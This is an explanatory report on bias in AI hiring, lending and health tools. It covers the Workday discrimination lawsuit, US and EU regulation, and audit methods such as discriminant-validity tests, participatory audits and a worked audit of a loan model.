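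By 2026 three more plaintiffs had joined the suit, with claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. Workday argued that California law did not apply to people who lived and sought jobs outside the state. On 22 June 2026 Lin disagreed, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be liable under state law for its own conduct, whether or not the employers are liable.

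Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities by using proxies for disability. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, gives employment gaps as an example. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it, so the dismissal doesn't show whether the tools are biased against this group.

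### What the plaintiffs still have to prove

The plaintiffs asked the court in September 2026 to let them represent much larger groups. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a small outlet's account of the filings, reports Workday's main arguments:

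- There is no evidence that the AI features scored or screened most of the people who joined.
- Employers decide whether to switch the features on, how to configure them and whom to reject.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it.
- Applicants described the same outcomes at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

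The last argument is weaker than it sounds because the people who joined the suit would mostly report rejections or silence, whether or not the tools had changed their chances. A better comparison would include all applicants. If applicants over 40 progressed at 70% of the rate of younger applicants where a feature was on, and at 95% where it was off, the feature would be a plausible cause, provided the employers and jobs were otherwise similar. If the ratio was 70% in both cases, something else would probably be the cause. But this comparison requires applicants' ages, which the plaintiffs lack.

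The plaintiffs have had trouble getting other data too. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe a 29 May 2026 order in which a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep the data from its own bias tests confidential, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not give up that protection by telling the public that it tests for bias. The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, since Workday had no legal right to demand it from them. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

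Workday says the claims are false, its software looks only at job qualifications, and its tests confirm that the tools do not harm protected groups. Because of the order, outsiders cannot check what Workday says about its tests. The order may also encourage firms to run their most informative tests through lawyers and publish only what a law such as Local Law 144 requires.

More than three years after Mobley sued, nobody has shown in court that the tools reject older, Black or disabled applicants more often, that the software causes any such gap, or that the employers lack a good reason for it. Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that Workday has said employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system during the period at issue, but that count does not measure disparate impact because it leaves out the applicants' ages. Lin is due to hear both November disputes on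 9 March 2027.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Mobley's federal case now depends entirely on disparate impact, because Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. According to the order, liability for unequal results pressures firms to consider race to avoid lawsuits, and considering race is itself discrimination. It also objects to treating unequal results as a sign of wrongdoing when nobody meant to discriminate.

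Defenders of the doctrine answer that a gap alone has never been enough for liability, because an employer can justify a rule that the job requires. They also point out that intent is a poor test for models, which can reproduce recruiters' prejudices even if the developer wants only accuracy. The concern about racial balancing has some basis, since many lenders keep race data from their modellers for fear of a disparate treatment claim. But a firm can often narrow a gap by improving its target or its data, without treating anyone differently because of race.

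The dispute over lending is mainly about the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB removed disparate impact from its lending regulation, arguing that the act bans discrimination *on the basis of* race and other traits and does not mention effects. Opponents reply that when Congress extended the act to race in 1976, a Senate committee report endorsed the effects test from *Griggs*, the employment case that established disparate impact. The change doesn't affect the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims in 2015. Mortgage applicants can still rely on that act, but people refused a car loan or credit card usually cannot.

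Because an executive order cannot repeal a statute, employees and applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. Several states have gone further. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and, since January 2026, have required employers to give notice when they use AI (Washington Legal Foundation [WLF], 2026). In Connecticut, employers have been unable since October 2026 to defend against a discrimination claim by saying that they used an automated tool, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

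Private lawsuits are an imperfect substitute for federal enforcement, though. An agency can investigate a firm and demand its records, while Mobley's lawyers have spent years trying to get the records they need. If agencies bring fewer cases, there will also be fewer public findings about how these tools treat people.

### Patient care decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies this to *patient care decision support tools*, a term that covers any tool staff use to support clinical decisions, from paper flowcharts to machine-learning models. Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

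This duty fits the old kidney equations well, because race was one of their inputs, but it fits other tools less well. The algorithm that predicted health costs did not use race, so a hospital checking only for race would have missed it, though its use of age and sex would have put it on the hospital's list. A model that reads chest X-rays may have no input that measures sex or race, even if it misses disease more often in women. The general ban on discrimination still covers such tools, but the specific duty to look for them depends on a model's inputs, so it may not reach bias that comes from the label a model is trained to predict.

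The regulation does not specify a metric or a maximum gap between groups. A hospital could reasonably begin by asking what each tool predicts, but the regulation does not explicitly require this.

### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating the choice of label. Its high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants, assess individuals' creditworthiness and triage emergency patients. Most duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops the system or has it developed, whereas New York's law places its duties on the employer.

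Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors for the system's intended purpose. Providers must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them. They must also state what they assume the data measure and represent, a step with no equivalent in a New York audit. A company that predicted health costs as a stand-in for need would have to put in writing its assumption that costs reflect need, and a regulator could then question it.

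The Act also allows providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias and no other data would do. Strict safeguards apply, and providers may still find that nobody has collected the data. But the permission addresses a problem that US lenders have largely handled by guessing people's ethnicity from their names and addresses.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must state the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must describe how the system performs for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used. But the provider chooses the metrics, and the Act sets no minimum impact ratio or maximum difference in error rates. A hiring system that accurately predicts managers' ratings could meet its stated accuracy level even if the managers underrate some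 staff. Whether anyone catches the underrating depends on how closely regulators examine the assumptions recorded under Article 10.

These duties were due to apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards detailing the requirements were not ready. Those standards matter because the Act does not define "sufficiently representative" or specify how many people from a small group a test set must include.

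## Audit methods: finding the harms a metric leaves out

The EU's AI Act will require providers to write down what they assume their data measure, and someone will then have to check those assumptions. Measuring accuracy on the same records can't test them, so an auditor has to use something other than the model's target, such as another recorded outcome, different weights for each kind of error, or the experience of the people the model is used to judge.

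### Testing for a forbidden target

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test of whether a model predicts something it shouldn't. Psychologists say a questionnaire for depression has *discriminant validity* if it measures depression and not a related condition such as anxiety. In the same way, an admissions model should predict academic success better than it predicts an applicant's gender. The test works as follows:

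1. Name one or more acceptable outcomes that could stand in for the goal, and one forbidden outcome that the model must not be predicting. For a law school, the acceptable outcomes might be first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam, and the forbidden one might be race.
2. Using one part of the data, calibrate the model's score separately to each outcome. The same score then gives a probability of good grades, of passing the bar exam and of being white.
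3. Using other people's records, calculate the loss for each outcome, for example the log loss.
4. Compare the losses. The model tells the outcomes apart only if its loss is higher on the forbidden outcome than on every acceptable one, by more than chance would explain.

Calibrating a model's score to race can reveal racial information that is hard to see in the raw score. For example, a score that predicts above-median grades will centre on 50%. In data where 93% of people are white, it will therefore look like a poor guess at race, even if it ranks white applicants above others.

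When there are several acceptable outcomes, Coston ranks the outcomes for each person by loss, from best predicted to worst, and tests whether the forbidden outcome's average rank is worse than chance. This is a weaker requirement than step 4. If the forbidden outcome came third out of four for everyone, its average rank would be 3, compared with 2.5 by chance. The model would pass even though it predicted the forbidden outcome better than one of the acceptable ones.

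Coston tried the test on law school records, with models that predict first-year grades from admission test scores and undergraduate grades. For the standard model, gender was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of people and the best predicted for 2.4%, so the test established discriminant validity for gender. The test did not establish it for race, which was the best predicted outcome for 91% of people. A second model, which Coston trained to hide race, also failed.

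The race result is hard to interpret because log loss depends on the base rate. Ignoring the score and giving everyone a 93% chance of being white produces an average loss of about 0.25, while giving everyone a 50% chance of above-median grades produces 0.69. The model would therefore fail the test for race even if its score contained no information about race.

The standard model's AUC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the base rate. It was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades, so the concern is real. But the second model's score correlated only weakly with race (0.10, against 0.39 for the standard model), and the base rate alone could explain why that model failed. An auditor could reduce this problem by measuring how much the score improves on a constant guess for each outcome.

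Coston also tested COMPAS, using rearrest within two years as the acceptable outcome. The test did not show that the scores predict rearrest better than they predict being under 25 (the AUCs were 0.70 and 0.69). But even in the highest-scoring tenth of defendants, only a third were under 25, so the base rate may have affected this result too. The test for race narrowly failed, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a limit of 0.025.

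Coston treats a failed test as inconclusive, since a small sample can also cause a failure. A pass doesn't show that the outcomes the auditor chose as acceptable really are acceptable. A model that predicts medical spending could pass easily if the auditor accepted spending as a stand-in for need. The auditor also needs data on the forbidden outcome, such as race, which lenders often don't have.

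Coston advises developers who fail the test to reconsider what the model should predict, and warns against adjusting the model until it passes. Anyone who plans to test several models should list them all in advance and apply a stricter standard to each, since every extra test is another chance of passing by luck.

### Comparing candidate labels on a small sample

A developer who reconsiders the target may have several candidate labels. Obermeyer and colleagues compared three labels for the same patients by training a full model on each. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) offers a quicker check called AEquity, which needs less than a tenth of the data.

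AEquity uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses records and then tries to reconstruct them. The auditor trains it on growing numbers of patients who share a group and a label, such as Black patients with high costs, and tracks how quickly the reconstruction error falls to estimate how many records the network needs to learn the group. If the estimates for Black and white patients with the same label differ a lot, the label probably picks out different kinds of patients in each group. The auditor then chooses the label with the smallest difference between the groups.

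Gulamali and colleagues tried this on the health-cost problem with 1,024 records, 3% of those available. Among patients classed as high-risk by total cost, the gap between Black and white patients was 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. Among patients classed as high-risk by number of active chronic conditions, the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.04 to 0.16). AEquity therefore supported the same choice of label as the original audit, with far fewer records.

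The result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which label was better. The method also measures how similar the selected patients are, which isn't the same as how accurate the label is. A label that missed the same half of the need in both groups might show no gap, and a good label might show a large one if a disease tends to produce different complications in each group. AEquity also can only compare recorded outcomes.

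The same estimates can help developers decide what data to collect. Under this method, developers use balanced sampling if combining two groups makes the data easier to learn, and collect more records from the harder-to-learn group if combining them makes the data harder to learn. In tests on chest X-rays, this approach narrowed the gaps in AUC by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis.

### What published measures cover

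Auditors who look beyond accuracy have plenty of measures to choose from. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 from 257 papers, each of which set out to measure how well AI systems follow an ethical principle such as fairness or privacy. Fairness accounted for 46% of the measures. Across all the principles, 57% of measures assessed the model and 43% its output, while 25% assessed how people interact with that output and 16% assessed the data. (Some measures cover more than one of these.)

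Rismani and colleagues used a 2023 taxonomy by Renee Shelby and others to see which harms the measures address. Three of its five categories are harms of allocation, service quality and representation. The other two are *interpersonal* harms, which affect people's relationships, privacy, well-being or control over their lives, and *social system* harms, which affect society on a large scale. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) list narrower types within most of these categories.

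| Category | Narrower types | Example | Share of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocative | Lost opportunities, lost money | A lender refuses a creditworthy applicant | 25.0% |
| Quality of service | Extra work, alienation, loss of a service or its benefits | An applicant repeats a video interview because the software garbled her accent | 6.7% |
| Representational | Stereotyping, demeaning or erasing a group, alienating its members, denying people the chance to identify themselves, treating social categories as fixed by nature | A form forces a mixed-race applicant to choose one race | 13.1% |
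| Interpersonal | Loss of control, loss of privacy, worse health or well-being, violence that technology makes easier | A borrower has to tell a lender whether she has enough to eat | 29.2% |
| Social system | Damage to information, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Several lenders' models avoid the same district, and its businesses close | 25.9% |

The large shares in the last two rows are misleading. Most of the interpersonal measures concern privacy or trust. All the social system measures concern information, such as whether users can understand a model, or the environment, so none would detect the district's decline. Almost all the fairness measures (96%) address the first three categories, so a lender that audited only for fairness would probably overlook the borrower's loss of privacy.

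The measures are also far removed from where people experience harm. Rismani and colleagues found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of one part of a system to a harm that users later experienced. A gap of five percentage points between two groups' error rates may be a warning, but it doesn't show how many people lost a home or a job. Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting them, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where to set the threshold.

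The main search ended in August 2023 and covered computing research, so the review leaves out most work on recent language models and any measures that companies have not made public. The researchers also had to use judgement to match measures to harms, especially when a measure could fit several categories.

### Asking the people a system affects

People without technical training can often describe harms that developers haven't thought to measure. The best evidence in health care comes from workshops in which 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents examined two real tools. One was SPARRA, which NHS Scotland uses to predict which patients are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The other was a prototype that analyses young children's speech to assess their bonds with their caregivers.

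*Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston, 2026) reports that participants named impacts missing from current taxonomies of risks and harms. The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) adds that some of the issues they raised didn't seem to have occurred to the tools' developers. Participants wanted the audit to count benefits as well as harms. They disliked having to pass or fail each aspect of a system, and asked for a third option for impacts that didn't fit either verdict.

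Participants had much more difficulty measuring the impacts and found the task daunting, although step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier metrics helped. This suggests that it makes sense for affected people to identify the harms and then work with analysts on how to count them.

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess a credit-rating model. Participants chose which characteristics to compare, which fairness metric to use for each and how large a gap to accept. They considered many characteristics beyond the legally protected ones, and some preferred to design their own metrics.

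The participants also set stricter limits than experts usually do. Luo and colleagues describe two common standards, the four-fifths rule and a gap of at most 10 percentage points. A bank that approves 90% of men and 81% of women meets both but would fail a five-point limit. But the participants' limits varied, so a lender would still have to decide whose to use. *EARN Fairness* (2024) describes one way to settle such differences. The researchers explained the metrics to 18 people individually, asked for their preferences, and then brought them together in teams to negotiate a shared choice.

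Both studies gave participants more influence than a real applicant has, but only over part of the decision. In the study by Luo and colleagues, each person in the data already had a label of good or bad credit, and participants judged fairness using that label. They could object to a gap between groups, but they did not choose whether the model should predict default, hardship or something else.

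### What participants notice and what they miss

In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) had 21 people search Wikipedia for "famous doctor" with two systems. The older system matched keywords and did badly. The neural one got a perfect score on a standard measure of relevance, but participants noticed that its results were mostly men and mostly European. A recruiter's ranked list of applicants could have the same flaw, because a relevance score doesn't measure whether some groups are underrepresented.

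Participants may not have noticed this without help. Earlier in the workshop, the organisers had shown them a search for "chemist" that returned few women and little ethnic diversity, to encourage them to think about representation. Experts also have metrics for how much exposure a ranking gives each group, so the audit mainly showed the weakness of measuring relevance alone.

The researchers then planted an error by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to an unrelated biography, which moved it from 17th place into the top five for a search on Tylenol, the painkiller. Participants at first accepted the results as genuine because the neural system's earlier success had made them trust it. They grew suspicious only after the organisers prompted them several times to look more closely. An automated check for repeated keywords might have caught the planted result immediately, so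 affected people and technical tests can complement each other.

Tantalaki and colleagues developed ECHO to try to predict harms before anyone builds a system. It produces a grid with a row for each kind of person involved, such as applicants or developers, and a column for each source of bias, such as unrepresentative data or a poor proxy. For each cell, people read a short scenario and choose up to two harms from Shelby's taxonomy. In hiring, 58% of those reading about unrepresentative data thought an applicant would lose opportunities, and 37% chose loss of control. In diagnosis, the researchers asked separately about representational harms to patients' social groups. When the problem was a poor proxy, 79% chose stereotyping and 63% chose denying people the chance to identify themselves.

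A grid like this could remind a hiring team to consider harms that no impact ratio includes. But 251 students, mostly in computer science, and ChatGPT filled it in, rather than applicants or patients. They chose from a fixed list, which left out social system harms, and couldn't add harms that the taxonomy had missed. With only about 16 responses per scenario, most of the differences between sources of bias are tentative.

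Nobody has yet shown that audits with affected people find more than expert audits of the same systems. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), 16 people looked for harms to queer communities in four scenarios. The paper acknowledges that it did not include a conventional audit for comparison, so it presents the work as a proof of concept.

### Who takes part, who gets paid and who has to listen

Audits tend to recruit people who are easy to reach. Rezk and colleagues advertised on a university campus, and most of their participants were under 35. All the participants in *Queering the Audits* came from a single conference and had technical backgrounds in AI. Neither approach is likely to reach someone who works two jobs and has been refused a loan.

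Researchers and companies also consult a system's users more often than the people it judges. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a review of how participatory AI projects recruit, counted 24 papers that involved people who use a system's decisions, such as caseworkers, and 14 that involved people subject to them. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) surveyed practitioners and found that 32% said their system affected people who don't use it, but only 11% had involved any of those people. Practitioners most often involved outsiders in testing prototypes and checking usability, which usually happen after the developers have chosen the target.

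Even a well-recruited group can't speak for everyone it is meant to represent. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems*, warns that relying on a few representatives can hide disagreement within a community or reproduce the views of its more powerful members. An auditor can partly guard against this by recording objections as well as the majority view.

Payment for participants also varies. Rezk and colleagues gave participants £40 for a two-and-a-half-hour workshop. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger project in which 194 people from 25 countries voted on recommendations for health data. Online voters were not paid. At the final meeting, the organisers offered everyone travel expenses and paid the patient committee's representatives, three of the 26 voters, for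 their time. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting Participatory AI Auditing of Generative AI Systems* notes that volunteer auditing risks exploiting unpaid labour, and its researchers are developing a scheme to pay contributors.

No one is required to act on the findings of most of these audits. Rezk and colleagues built their own search engine, Luo and colleagues used a public dataset, and the ECHO scenarios were hypothetical, so no company could be held to account. The Scottish workshops examined a tool in real use, but they were meant to design better ways of auditing. The health-data recommendations are voluntary, and Alderman and colleagues say they should prompt inquiry rather than serve as a checklist.

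An audit has more force when an organisation with its own power runs it. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) reports an audit of Uber's pay in which drivers helped set the questions. The researchers designed analyses around the drivers' concerns instead of applying existing formal metrics. They worked with a group that organises workers and brings lawsuits, so the group could use the results in a campaign or in court.

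Regulators could also attach consequences to an audit's findings. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose that firms disclose an *error profile*, meaning how often a system makes each kind of mistake in each group. Strong disparities between groups, or far more mistakes of one kind than another, would create a presumption that the firm must disclose more. The firm could rebut this presumption by justifying the pattern. A bank whose model rarely approves people who would default but often refuses good borrowers might have designed it around the bank's own costs. Firms could publish these figures without revealing trade secrets. But an error profile measures mistakes against the system's labels, so it can miss flaws in the labels themselves. A model that predicted health costs accurately for both groups would not trigger the presumption,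 even if cost were a poor measure of need.

### A worked audit of a loan model

An auditor can combine these methods to examine the bank that approved 850 of 1,000 applicants, with 700 approvals from the majority and 150 from the minority. The bank's default rate of 4.7% and impact ratio of 0.86 both look acceptable.

The auditor begins by listing who is affected and how. She recruits and pays a group of recent applicants, including some whom the bank refused, and asks the bank to agree in advance to answer their findings in writing. Together they produce a list like this one, and she marks which harms the bank's two metrics include:

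| Who is affected | Harm | In the default rate? | In the impact ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who default | Fees and a damaged credit record | Yes, but not how severe it is | No |
| Borrowers who repay by missing other bills | Hardship and new debts | No | No |
| Borrowers who pay too much for their risk | Lost money | No | No |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | No loan, or a costlier one elsewhere | No | Only as a gap between groups |
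| Applicants who must supply extra documents | Lost time and privacy | No | No |
| People who expect a refusal and never apply | Lost opportunity | No | No |

Next she recalculates the results for approved borrowers under other targets. Credit bureau files show who fell behind on other debts while repaying the bank, and the bank's own records show what each borrower paid. Suppose she finds the following:

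| What counts as a bad outcome | Majority borrowers (700) | Minority borrowers (150) |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulting on this loan | 32 (4.6%) | 8 (5.3%) |
| Defaulting on this loan or falling behind on another debt | 80 (11.4%) | 45 (30.0%) |
| Paying at least 3 points more interest than others with the same predicted risk | 35 (5.0%) | 30 (20.0%) |

The bank's chosen target shows almost no gap. Under the second definition, the number of bad outcomes rises from 40 to 125, and minority borrowers are more than twice as likely to have one. The third definition concerns the price of the loan, so predicting default more accurately wouldn't necessarily fix it.

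Next, the auditor looks at the refused applicants' other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did. Of the 150 people refused, 120 have another loan or card, and 72 of those kept up their payments. If payments on other debts are a reliable guide to whether someone would have repaid this loan, the bank wrongly refused between 72 and 102 people, depending on how many of the 30 without records would have repaid.

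| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 100 | 50 |
| Have another debt on record | 85 | 35 |
| Kept up payments on it | 46 | 26 |
| Possible number of wrong refusals | 46–61 | 26–41 |
| Approved borrowers who repaid | 668 | 142 |
| False positive rate | 6–8% | 15–22% |

The bank passes the four-fifths rule, but it is roughly two to three and a half times as likely to refuse a good minority borrower as a good majority borrower. This estimate is based on only 35 minority applicants with records, so the auditor should report a wide margin of error.

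She then prices the mistakes. At the prices used earlier, a default costs the bank $6,000 and a lost good customer costs it $1,500. A wrongful refusal costs the applicant $2,500, and a default costs the borrower $4,000. The net benefit of refusing these 150 people, compared with lending to them, is:

| Costs counted | 100 majority refusals | 50 minority refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's only | $142,500 to $255,000 | −$7,500 to $105,000 |
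| Plus harm to refused borrowers | −$10,000 to $140,000 | −$110,000 to $40,000 |
| Plus harm to borrowers who default | $146,000 to $356,000 | −$74,000 to $136,000 |

When everyone's costs are counted, refusing the majority applicants was worthwhile whatever the auditor assumes about the missing outcomes. Refusing the minority applicants may not have been worthwhile, even if she counts only the bank's costs. The bank therefore has a business reason to review those 50 files again. It could start by checking whether thin credit records explain the refusals and whether other information would identify the good borrowers.

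Finally, the auditor records what she couldn't measure and who might be able to:

- Nobody knows whether the 30 refused applicants without other debts would have repaid. The bank could find out about similar people by lending small amounts to a random sample of them and accepting some losses.
- The bank has no records of people who never applied. A survey of local residents could estimate how many expected a refusal.
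- Other lenders may have refused the same applicants. A credit bureau or regulator could link the applications, but the bank can't.
- Some applicants found the questions about their finances humiliating. Interviews can describe that harm, but there may be no sensible way to turn it into a rate.

She publishes this list beside the error rates, with a blank instead of a zero for each missing figure.
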